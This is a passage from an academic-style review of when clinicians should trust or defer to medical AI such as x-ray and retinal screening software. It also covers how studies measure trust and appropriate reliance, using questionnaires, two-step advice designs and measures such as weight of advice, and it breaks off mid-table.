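Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger grounds for trust than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic. But a radiologist is best placed to supply expert knowledge, and she depends on someone else's study for validation. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, adds that clinicians can rarely judge whether the training data represent their own patients. A doctor who doesn't know the details of a drug trial can still count on the drug having met clear standards, but Berz thinks approval of an AI system doesn't yet give the same assurance.

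Even the local record is less useful to one person than it looks, because one person sees too few cases to detect a change reliably. The update in the earlier example doubled the software's misses from 4 to 8 in every 100 cases of pneumonia. After such an update, a radiologist who learns the final diagnosis in 50 such cases should expect four misses instead of two, but she has almost a one-in-four chance of seeing two or fewer and noticing nothing. A hospital that pools a year's cases is much less likely to overlook the change.

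In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that their list of grounds is neither complete nor ranked. They ask physicians to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality, but not to become programmers. This is a sensible minimum, but a physician who meets it has still checked only a small part of what makes the software reliable, and she depends on developers, regulators and her hospital for the rest.

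Those people can make mistakes too, especially if they rely on a single score. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups. Durán argues that it still gave nobody a justified belief that a person was a criminal, because a reliable program also needs sound scientific practice and a research community able to reject bad methods. The example supports this less strongly than it seems to, because Durán also doubts that the program would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs, and if it didn't, it was unreliable to begin with.

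A reliable system can also become unreliable when conditions change. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a program that correctly learns to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may then overestimate the severity of tumours in patients from that area. Surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and nobody would notice, because a patient who didn't need the operation looks just like one whom it cured. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment.

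### Trusting a good system for a bad reason

If users cannot access most of the evidence about a system, they will often trust it for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Starke and Ienca classify the ways trust and distrust can be misplaced. Like Nickel, they treat trust as giving a system discretion over a medical question, but they also require the user to have assessed the system. They distinguish eight cases, with examples, by whether the user trusts or distrusts the system, whether it is trustworthy, and whether the user's reason is good.

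| | Good reason | Bad reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting a trustworthy system | It has a good record and proper validation | It is convenient to use |
| Trusting an untrustworthy system | Its advice for this patient happens to agree with human judgement | The developer advertises aggressively |
| Distrusting a trustworthy system | It has given one dangerous recommendation | The user is antisemitic and the company's head is Jewish |
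| Distrusting an untrustworthy system | Its developers trained it only on populations unlike the patient's | The user imagines that the company's head belongs to a secret cabal |

Starke and Ienca approve of only two cases: trusting a trustworthy system for a good reason, and distrusting an untrustworthy one for a good reason. A patient who trusts a trustworthy system because it is convenient is recommended the same drug as a patient who looked into the system's record, and benefits just as much. They still count his trust as a failure, because someone who trusts whatever is convenient will also trust a bad system that is convenient. They compare justified trust to knowledge, which on the traditional analysis requires a belief to be justified as well as true.

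Suppose a radiologist trusts her software because it opens inside the program she already uses. The hospital then switches to a cheaper product that opens in the same window but misses twice as many cases of pneumonia. She trusts the new product as much as the old one because nothing she was paying attention to has changed. Trusting software for this bad reason did no harm while the software was good, but it left her patients unprotected after the switch.

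Whether a reason for trusting a system is good also depends on the hospital. Starke and Ienca allow patients who can't assess a system themselves to rely on a regulator's approval, if suitable trials support it. By the same logic, "the hospital installed it" is a decent reason if the hospital tests software before buying it, but not if it buys whatever is cheapest. A radiologist who trusts a system for this reason therefore needs some grounds for believing that her hospital does the testing.

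Some of the other cases are less convincing. One recommendation that agrees with human judgement is very weak evidence about a system, so it seems odd to call it a good reason for trust. A doctor who rejects one dangerous recommendation is right to do so, and the only mistake is ignoring the system's advice from then on. But the taxonomy identifies a limitation of many experiments. If researchers only count how often clinicians accept correct advice, they can't tell who accepted it for a good reason.

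### From the institution to the patient

In October 2026, the ophthalmologist Joel Hanhart and Anat Zohar, who studies how people monitor their own thinking, argued in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* that good reasons to trust the organizations behind a medical AI program may not be good reasons to rely on its output. In their view, clinicians can properly trust developers, regulators and hospitals, because these make commitments and can answer for breaking them. Regulatory clearance, published trials and a hospital's decision to buy the program can justify that trust. But Hanhart and Zohar say this evidence is not enough to justify relying on the program's output for a particular patient, which a clinician has to justify case by case.

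Hanhart and Zohar's main example is IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In 2018, it became the first diagnostic AI system that US regulators authorised to work without a physician's review. In its main trial, it detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. Hanhart and Zohar imagine a trainee whose patient is 58, has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years, and has just had a negative result. The image quality is acceptable but near the lower limit of the range on which the developers validated the system.

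The trainee can't simply apply the trial's results, because the trial recruited extra patients likely to have the disease. If 10% of a clinic's patients have it, then out of every 1,000 patients IDx-DR will miss the disease in about 13 and correctly clear about 816, so roughly one in 65 negative results is wrong. If 30% have it, roughly one in 18 is wrong. These figures assume that the program performs as it did in the trial, which is doubtful for a poor image.

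Clinicians already rely on colleagues whose reasoning they can't inspect, but Hanhart and Zohar give two reasons why relying on a program is different. First, a clinician can question a colleague, argue with him and hold him responsible, even if he can't explain why a nodule looks malignant to him. She can't do this with a program. Second, the pattern of errors is different. A tired radiologist's misses are largely unrelated from one patient to the next, but a program may fail a whole group of patients in every hospital that uses it. Hanhart and Zohar cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed when an outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

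The third contrast is that the evidence for a program comes from its performance across a population, while a clinician has a duty to the individual patient. Hanhart and Zohar accept that AI can improve care across a population, as it did in a large randomised trial of breast screening. They think there would still be a gap between evidence about a population and a decision about one patient, however good the data became.

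Like medical AI, all diagnostic tests rest on population statistics. A laboratory knows how often a blood test is wrong only because researchers tried it on many people, and a colleague's reputation comes from other patients too. If group statistics gave no reason to believe anything about an individual, doctors would have to give up blood tests as well. Hanhart and Zohar are right that a good average "entails nothing" about this patient, but evidence can support a conclusion without entailing it. In Goldman's example, an espresso machine's record is a good reason to expect that the next cup will be drinkable.

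So the third contrast doesn't separate AI from other tests. The argument is stronger if it is about recognising exceptions. Doctors know that a potassium test can read too high if red blood cells burst in the tube, so they can repeat a suspicious result. With an AI program, they may not know what makes a patient an exception.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch make a similar point about drugs that work for unknown reasons. They say a doctor who prescribes one at least knows the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in the trials, whereas a neural network might combine hundreds of variables, including coffee consumption and holidays in Italy, into a pattern that makes no sense to anyone. Developers could publish the same facts about the patients in their validation studies, but the doctor still wouldn't know which facts mattered to the result.

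Hanhart and Zohar's advice fits this version of the argument. They want clinicians to know which population a program's developers validated it on, whether the patient belongs to it, and when the program is likely to fail, much as a prescriber knows a drug's indications and harms. Clinicians who follow this advice still reason from groups to individuals, but they use a more suitable group. This supports Hanhart and Zohar's conclusion that approval isn't enough on its own, because approval covers certain patients and images, and someone has to check that this patient and image are among them. When a program like IDx-DR works without a physician, the clinic has to build that check into its procedures.

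### Must clinicians defer to a more accurate system?

A clinician may make all these checks and still disagree with the software. Bjerring and Busch argue that if a system is more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than she is, she has an obligation to follow it, other things being equal. They reason that just as a general practitioner who can't interpret an MRI scan should adopt the specialist's opinion, the specialist should adopt the system's if it surpasses her in these respects. Their working assumption is that future systems will do so, and they accept that other reasons could override the obligation, such as practical know-how that no program can capture or a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care.

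Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose the software correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 films as showing pneumonia or not, while the radiologist alone classifies 900 correctly. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the software is right in 50 more disagreements than she is. If their mistakes never overlap, they disagree on 150 films, and the software is right about 100 of them. Unless she has reason to think a particular film is an exception, she should expect to be the one who is wrong when they disagree.

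Few future doctors seem to accept this. In *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 participants agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail when a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about treatment, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. However, the question didn't say that the algorithm was more accurate than the physician.

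Berz, writing about English negligence law, objects that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient. To prove a doctor negligent for not deferring to the system, a claimant would have to show that its superiority was decisive in that case. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of doctors. The systems' general accuracy would have given the other 15% no reason to defer. But few doctors know their own error rates, and a doctor with no evidence about hers should suspect that she is among the 85%.

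A better objection to automatic deference is the same study's finding that groups combining people and AI did better than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes counting such gains as evidence that the human-AI team is reliable. In the x-ray example, a radiologist who corrects 20 of the software's mistakes but wrongly changes 10 of its correct readings gets 960 films right, compared with 950 if she always defers. If she corrects 20 but wrongly changes 40, she gets only 930 right. The duty to defer therefore depends partly on whether clinicians can tell when the software is wrong, which only studies of clinicians can settle.

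Berz also worries that a general duty could improve average outcomes at the expense of a minority, if the system does worse for patients with rare conditions or from groups underrepresented in its training data. Berz thinks a legal duty could still arise where a regulator has approved the system, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand its limits and why it made the recommendation. Doctors who departed from its advice would then have to explain why. But requiring that the doctor understand the recommendation would excuse her for ignoring an opaque system even when it was demonstrably better for patients like hers, and when computational reliabilists would say she had good reason to believe it.

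Even then, believing the system doesn't determine how to treat the patient. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups are putting safety first and can accept the algorithm's estimate.

Patients' values also matter, and Bjerring and Busch think that deferring to opaque systems makes it harder to respect them. They imagine a patient, Mary, whose doctor follows a highly accurate network that nobody can interpret. It recommends removing both her breasts and predicts that the hormone treatment she would prefer is unlikely to work. The doctor can describe the side effects of each option, but not why the hormone treatment scored so badly. If it was because many women stopped taking their tablets,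 Mary might reasonably expect to do better than they did, but her doctor can't tell her whether that was the reason.

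## What do people and questionnaires mean by trust in AI?

Whether a radiologist ought to trust her x-ray software depends on the software and on her evidence about it. Psychologists who study whether she does trust it need something they can observe, and they use the word "trust" for several different measures, such as a rating on a questionnaire or a decision to follow the software's advice.

### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

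Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish between a system's actual trustworthiness, its perceived trustworthiness, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour. Suppose x-ray software reads 90 films in 100 correctly, but a radiologist believes it gets 97 right. The first figure describes the software's actual trustworthiness for this task, and the second describes her perception of it. Her stated willingness to rely on the software expresses an attitude, while reporting pneumonia because the software flagged it is behaviour. A hospital that surveys its radiologists can learn about their beliefs and attitudes, but high ratings are only weak evidence that the software reads films well.

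Lee and See's model already allowed for a gap between attitude and behaviour, and Everett and colleagues report cases in both directions. Some people say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. Others say they don't trust a system much but act on its advice. In a cross-cultural study led by Scott Claessens, participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but changed their judgements about equally in response to both.

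Those participants may not have trusted AI more than they admitted. Other researchers call the same behaviour persuasion, and a good argument can persuade someone who has no trust in its source. If the advisers persuaded them in this way, the questionnaire and the behaviour measured different things. This explanation works less well for x-ray software that displays "85%" and gives no argument. A radiologist who changes her mind after seeing that number is trusting the software itself to some extent, unless she is just too tired to disagree.

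### What the questionnaires contain

Most researchers use questionnaires to measure trust in AI, and Everett and colleagues list 12 of them with sample items. The trust in automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, is widely used. Respondents rate 12 statements, including "The system is reliable", "The system has integrity" and "The system is deceptive".

Averaging people's ratings of reliability and integrity can hide what they think. A radiologist might know that the software reads every film well but recommends too many follow-up scans because its maker also sells scans, and so rate it 7 out of 7 for reliability and 1 for integrity. A new colleague who has never used the software and has no opinion of it might choose 4 for both. Both people's ratings average 4.

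Malle and Ullman designed a 16-item measure that scores performance trust and moral trust separately. The performance items cover reliability ("can count on") and capability ("skilled"), and the moral items cover sincerity ("authentic") and ethicality ("has integrity"). Claessens and Everett compared 20 AI systems and found that the stronger indicator of overall trust varied by system. It was performance for Google Maps and morality for autonomous killer drones.

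Researchers using any questionnaire have to consider its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the concept it is said to measure. Many trust scales include statements about how well the system works. Suppose researchers tell radiologists that the software is 95% accurate, and scores then rise on a trust scale containing the item "The system is reliable". This may only show that people tend to believe a system is reliable when they are told so. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that separating trust from expectations of performance is hard, and suspect that it may not even be desirable. But researchers who want to know whether such expectations cause trust have to measure the two separately.

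The name of a subscale can also be misleading. Lee and See's notion of purpose included whether a machine's designers intended to serve the user's interests. One questionnaire that builds on their work has a purpose subscale, but a sample item is "The system is programmed specifically to complete this task". The software that recommends too many scans could get full marks on that item.

Developers often support a scale by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to its items go together. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r*,

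α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If the average correlation between items is 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56, but twelve give 0.84. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even if its items are only weakly correlated. A three-item scale for trust in automation reached 0.97, which requires an average correlation above 0.9. Two of its items are "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable". People evidently answer them similarly, but that doesn't show whether the items measure trust.

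A high trust score doesn't always mean that the trust is justified. *The Value of Trust* holds that trust should normally follow the evidence rather than go beyond it. Some questionnaires have a "faith" subscale, on which respondents say whether they believe the system rather than themselves when they are unsure about its result. A radiologist who knows that the software makes half as many mistakes as she does has good reason to agree, but a colleague who knows nothing about its record might agree just as strongly and get the same score.

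Trust scores are also hard to compare between countries. In a review of more than 500 studies, Dang and Li found that average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Everett and colleagues warn that such gaps may partly reflect who took part, how people in different cultures use rating scales, and whether they understand the items in the same way.

### Sending money to a machine

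Some researchers avoid questionnaires by adapting the trust game, an experiment from economics. The first player receives money, say £10, and can send any part of it to a second player. In the usual version, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. The amount sent measures the first player's trust, and the amount returned measures the second player's trustworthiness. In the adapted game, an AI system takes the place of the second player.

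The flaw, as Everett and colleagues point out, is that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. Sending £10 to a stranger is risky because the stranger would like to keep it. A program with no use for money has no reason to keep it, so the first player only has to guess which rule the program follows. She is then in much the same position as Kant's neighbours, who relied on his habits without needing to think about his motives.

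### What studies in healthcare have measured

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with medical AI, published between January 2015 and October 2025. Only 57 of them explicitly measured trust, some in more than one way.

| Type of measure | Studies using it, out of 57 | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report | 41 | Ratings of trust, confidence, willingness to use the system or its perceived accuracy |
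| Qualitative | 19 | Interviews and focus groups |
| Behaviour | 17 | Adopting the system, overriding it, changing a decision |
| Calibration | 6 | How often trust was appropriate, or agreement with a reference standard |

In 28 of the 57 studies, researchers reported that trust, confidence or willingness to use AI had increased. Strong and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that clinicians rely on AI appropriately. Researchers measured trust in many different ways, mostly by self-report, so the review can't establish whether clinicians rely on AI more or less than their stated trust suggests, or by how much. Strong and colleagues recommend that future studies combine ratings, observed behaviour and a comparison with the correct answer.

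Self-reports of trust can be hard to interpret. For example, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, asked 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians in Atlanta whether they would trust AI with different kinds of patients. Of these, 43 (75%) said they would trust it with stable patients, 27 (47%) with patients who were deteriorating, and 25 (44%) with the critically ill.

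The clinicians may have thought that AI is less accurate for very sick patients, or that it is equally accurate for everyone but its mistakes are easier to catch and less harmful when the patient is stable. A hospital would respond differently to each belief. Better predictions would help with the first, but a second check on each recommendation might suit the other. Only 27 of the 57 clinicians agreed in the survey that AI provides reliable insights, so at least 16 would trust AI with stable patients without agreeing that it is reliable. This suggests that accuracy wasn't the only consideration.

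It is also unclear what kind of AI the 57 participants had in mind, since 35 of them had never used AI in clinical practice and the scenarios were hypothetical. This matters because people's answers depend on the kind of AI. In a global survey of 48,340 people by Gillespie and colleagues, respondents trusted AI for healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff.

### What would count as evidence of trust?

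The philosophical accounts of trust imply different tests, and a study that measures trust on one account may reveal little about trust on another.

| Account of trust | What would be evidence of it | How researchers could record it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and See: an attitude that the system will help achieve one's goals | Expecting the system to perform well | Performance items, such as "The system is reliable" |
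| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman: willingness to be vulnerable | Accepting a risk that depends on the system | Questions about willingness to rely on it, or a choice to delegate with something at stake |
| Baier: reliance on good will | Believing that the trusted party cares, and feeling betrayed if it fails | Benevolence items, such as "will act in my best interest", record the belief but not the sense of betrayal |
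| Normative accounts: thinking that the trusted party has an obligation | Blaming the trusted party if it fails | Ratings of blame after a failure |
| Ferrario and colleagues: relying without control | Choosing to check less | Logs of how often users check, or vigilance items such as "I am careful when using" the system |
| Nguyen: an unquestioning attitude | Still not checking after an ordinary reason for doubt | Logs of checking before and after a warning |
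| Nickel: giving the system discretion and thinking that it ought to answer well | Letting the system settle the question, and holding it to a standard | Choices to delegate record the first part, but the second needs its own question |

None of the sample items Everett and colleagues list concerns betrayal or blame, the two reactions the sceptics treat as signs of real trust. Ryan could therefore accept almost any result from these questionnaires. If radiologists rate the software as highly reliable, Ryan would say they have confidence in it and think it is competent, which people can do without trusting it. High ratings for benevolence or integrity would be more interesting, but Ryan could reply that the respondents are wrong about the software.

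The behavioural measures also leave out whether clinicians check a system's advice, which is the important question for Ferrario and colleagues. Adopting a system, overriding it and changing a decision all concern whether clinicians follow the advice. A radiologist who examines every film carefully and agrees with the software each time has the same agreement rate as one who never looks at the films, but only the second is relying on the software without checking it. Even a log of checks isn't conclusive, because a radiologist who would rather keep checking may stop when the queue gets too long.

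Suppose a radiologist has happily stopped opening the films that her software marks as normal. She gives the software the lowest score for benevolence, and she would blame the hospital if it missed a pneumonia. She trusts the software on Ferrario and colleagues' account but not on Baier's. Researchers who used only one of these measures would report either that she trusted it or that she didn't, and would mislead readers who had the other account in mind.

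### How people talk about trusting AI

Many people seem happy to say that they trust AI, although the sceptics think such trust makes no sense. Everett and colleagues cite work by Landes, Claessens and Everett in which participants accepted "I trust the AI" as a natural and meaningful sentence, but not the same sentence about the moon or the number five. This is a problem for Hatherley's comparison of trusting software to trusting the sun to rise, because ordinary speakers apparently find it more natural to talk of trusting a program than a celestial body.

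People treat machines less consistently. *The Ethics of Terminology* (Deroy, 2023) reviews experiments in which people accepted a robot's apology, punished a robot that admitted wrongdoing, and explained a robot's actions in the same terms as a person's. In other experiments, people returned fewer favours to an AI system than to a human stranger, and stopped cooperating once they knew their partner was a bot. Brain areas used to think about other minds were also less active when people talked to a robot than to a person.

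In the 2025 study *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy tested whether the word "trustworthy" affects people's judgements. They randomly assigned 478 online participants to read a description of either "trustworthy AI" (241 people) or "reliable AI" (237 people). Both groups then read the same three scenarios about AI that helps drivers plan a route, park or steer, with only the words "trustworthy" and "reliable" and their variants changed. Participants rated the AI's accountability and blameworthiness on a five-point scale, along with their confidence in driving with it and learning to drive with it.

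Dorsch and Deroy expected the word "trustworthy" to lower ratings of blame and accountability compared with "reliable", but neither difference was significant. Average ratings were 3.50 for blame and 3.47 for accountability in the "trustworthy" group, and 3.52 and 3.53 in the "reliable" group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in blame ran from about −0.10 to 0.14, so a large effect is unlikely. Confidence didn't differ significantly either.

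Participants also answered eight general questions about AI in cars, and the groups differed on two. The "trustworthy" group was more inclined to say that learning to use the AI would be easy (p = 0.048) and that such AI cares about our well-being (p = 0.003). Only the second result remains significant under a common correction for multiple tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006 for eight questions. As Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge, that result has a simple explanation, because the description of trustworthy AI had told participants that it "should care about ethical norms".

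Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers escape responsibility. The experiment is only indirect evidence about this, because participants rated how blameworthy the AI was, not the carmaker. Calling the AI trustworthy could protect the carmaker without changing how much people blame the AI. A better test for medical AI would be to describe a missed pneumonia to people and have them divide the blame among the software, its maker, the radiologist and the hospital.

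The blame ratings also raise a problem for the normative accounts. Participants who read about AI described as merely "reliable" still gave it blame ratings slightly above the midpoint of the scale. The description may not have changed how they thought about AI. If it did, people will blame a machine they regard as only reliable, so blame isn't a good sign that they trust it.

### Can ordinary usage refute the sceptics?

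The sceptics can't dismiss evidence about ordinary usage as irrelevant, because they rely on it themselves. Hatherley's case began with the observation that it would be odd to say that Stan the burglar trusts Jane. If it is evidence about trust that this sentence sounds odd, then it is also evidence that "I trust the AI" sounds natural.

The fact that people say "I trust the AI" isn't decisive evidence, because people naturally say many things that aren't literally true. Juri Viehoff gives the example "My laptop loves to crash while I teach!" in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* A sceptic can say that "I trust the AI" is also a figure of speech, or that the speaker wrongly imagines the AI to be something like a person. To rule out these replies, researchers would have to find out what else people believe about the AI. Someone who means "trust" in Baier's sense should also think that the AI could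 betray them.

Deroy offers three interpretations of the mixed evidence about how people think of AI. People may have stretched the category of human beings to include AI as an unusual member. They may have formed a new category that is neither human nor machine. Or they may hold what the anthropologist Dan Sperber called semi-propositional beliefs, which they accept as the right thing to say without working out what follows from them. For example, someone may accept that dead spirits watch the living, that watching requires eyes, and that dead spirits have no eyes. Similarly, people may say that a driverless car made a mistake, that only something with intentions can make mistakes, and that cars have no intentions.

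If the third interpretation is right, researchers could learn little from questionnaires about whether people trust AI in Baier's sense. A radiologist might sincerely agree that her software "has integrity" because that seems the right way to talk about good software, but deny that it has any principles or motives.

Deroy criticises the use of "trustworthy AI" by public bodies such as the European Commission's expert group. Such bodies sometimes have good reason to follow popular usage even when it is scientifically imprecise. For example, official documents in many countries treat alcohol separately from "drugs" because the public does, although alcohol is also an addictive substance. Deroy thinks this defence would work for "trustworthy AI" only if people really did classify AI as human, and the evidence doesn't establish that. If people have a new category for AI, it is arbitrary to describe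 AI in terms borrowed from humans instead of machines. If their beliefs are semi-propositional, official language may encourage them to think about AI incoherently.

Deroy also considers other defences of the term "trust". It would be accurate if AI had the moral capacities that trust requires, but philosophers and scientists don't agree that it has them, and nobody has reliably forecast that it will have them. Lawyers might reply that the law already treats corporations as persons, even though they aren't human. Deroy allows that AI might get a similar status, but then official texts should state that they use "trust" by analogy, and most don't.

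For Viehoff, neither intuitions nor surveys can settle the dispute, because people can choose to change their concepts. Astronomers did this in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Viehoff therefore asks how well a concept of trust would do four jobs:

- distinguish trust from reliance
- explain why people act and cooperate as they do
- account for their feelings when trust fails
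- make sense of distrust

Viehoff finds that neither a concept of trust limited to agents nor one that extends to things is clearly better, as long as everyone knows which concept they are using.

People sometimes define a word one way and use it another. Viehoff borrows an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, whose children's school would probably have defined "parent" as a biological mother or father but used the word for whoever looked after the child. People might similarly call software trustworthy while still associating trust with good will and responsibility, which software lacks. The sceptics would resolve this mismatch by no longer applying the word to software. Viehoff points out that people could instead keep using it and change their definition.

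Dorsch and Deroy conclude from their experiment that public bodies and companies would lose nothing by saying "reliable" instead. That is reasonable as a conclusion about acceptance, since the two groups' total acceptance scores didn't differ significantly. But Viehoff argues that the language of trust can also put pressure on designers. If radiologists announce that they distrust a program, many listeners will take them to mean that somebody has failed to meet an obligation, and the maker may respond. "We have decided not to rely on it" doesn't carry the same accusation, and neither would "distrust" if everyone came to think of trust as merely not checking. Viehoff sees this as some reason to prefer a moderate account such as Nickel's, which allows trust in software but keeps the expectation that it ought to do its job.

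This proposal depends on whether people can learn to use "trust" without imagining that the software cares about them, and Viehoff concedes that the word's associations may be hard to lose. The car experiment gives slight reason to think people can learn this. If participants said that AI cares about our well-being because the description mentioned caring, then a short definition can influence what people think the word implies. Researchers could test this by giving one group of clinicians that description and another group Nickel's account, then asking both groups whether the software cares about patients.

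## How is appropriate reliance measured?

If a radiologist reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray that her software has flagged for it, that doesn't show she relied on the software, because she may have reached the same conclusion without it. To find out whether the software changed her mind, researchers need to know what she thought before she saw its output.

### Deciding twice

Most researchers who measure appropriate reliance ask participants to judge a case alone, then show them the AI's advice and ask them to decide again. Psychologists developed this procedure to study advice between people, and call it the judge-advisor system because the participant judges how to use the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence in it. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation,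 identified the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it, and predicted again.

In a one-step design, participants see the case and the advice together and decide once. Researchers can count how often people accept correct and incorrect advice, but Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this doesn't show whether the advice persuaded participants or merely matched what they already thought. Suppose two radiologists miss the same pneumonia on a film that the software marked as normal. One noticed the patch but dismissed it after seeing the software's reading, while the other never noticed it. A one-step experiment records the same mistake for both, although the software misled only one of them. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference is very important ethically.

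The two-step design has drawbacks too. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer the one-step design because in much real work nobody makes an independent judgement before the AI gives its advice. They also warn that people may cling to their first guess.

Whether people see the AI's answer before or after making their own judgement seems to affect their behaviour. In a 2021 experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the other only after making their own. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and found that people who judged first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow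 it. A hospital whose software outlines a patch as soon as the film opens therefore can't assume that its radiologists will behave as they would in an experiment where they judged first. Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists who read x-rays with an AI tool.

### Eight possible sequences

A person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the person's final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible sequences. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of labelling these sequences.

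| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
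| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

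The traditional view leaves out the first judgement, so it also works for one-step experiments. However, it counts every mistake a radiologist shares with the software as over-reliance, even if she made it before seeing the software's reading.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view, which classifies only cases where a person's first judgement differs from the AI's advice. If a radiologist and her software agree and she keeps her answer, we can't tell whether she relied on her own judgement or the software. If they agree and she changes her answer, she isn't relying on either.

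Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view to capture whether the AI's influence helps or harms the person deciding. Its terms can be misleading. Under this view, a radiologist who corrects her mistake by taking the AI's good advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", although this is a success under the other two views. "Over-reliance" here seems to mean only that the AI's answer replaced hers.

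### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. A radiologist who always accepts her software's answer scores 100% on both, even if the software is often wrong.

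For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 25%, the software displays 85%, and she revises her estimate to 43%. She has moved 18 of the 60 points toward the software's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she fully adopted it. With yes-or-no decisions, the weight in any disagreement is either 0 or 1, so the average weight is the fraction of disagreements in which she switched to the software's answer.

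*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational weight because averaging two independent estimates usually improves accuracy. That is reasonable when the two sources are about equally good, but a radiologist whose software is far more accurate than she is should give it more than half the weight.

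An average weight can also hide how people use advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) notes that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3, although they never compromise. In the paper's experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display and then saw a machine's estimate. Most compromised, but the researchers could establish this only by looking at each person's individual responses.

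### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues use two measures that account for whether the advice was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person switches to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person keeps the right answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1.

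Suppose two radiologists, A and B, read the same 200 films for pneumonia. Before seeing the software's readings, they have identical results. On 125 films, both the reader and the software are right. Only the reader is right on 15, only the software on 45, and neither on 15. Each reader alone gets 140 films right and the software alone gets 170. We assume that seeing the software's readings doesn't help either radiologist with the 15 films that neither reader nor software got right.

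After seeing the software's readings, A switches to the correct reading on 36 of the 45 films where only the software was right, and keeps her own reading on 6 of the 15 where only she was right. B switches correctly on 27 of the 45 and keeps the original reading on 12 of the 15.

| Measure | Reader A | Reader B | Always following the software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement fraction | 185/200 = 92.5% | 170/200 = 85% | 100% |
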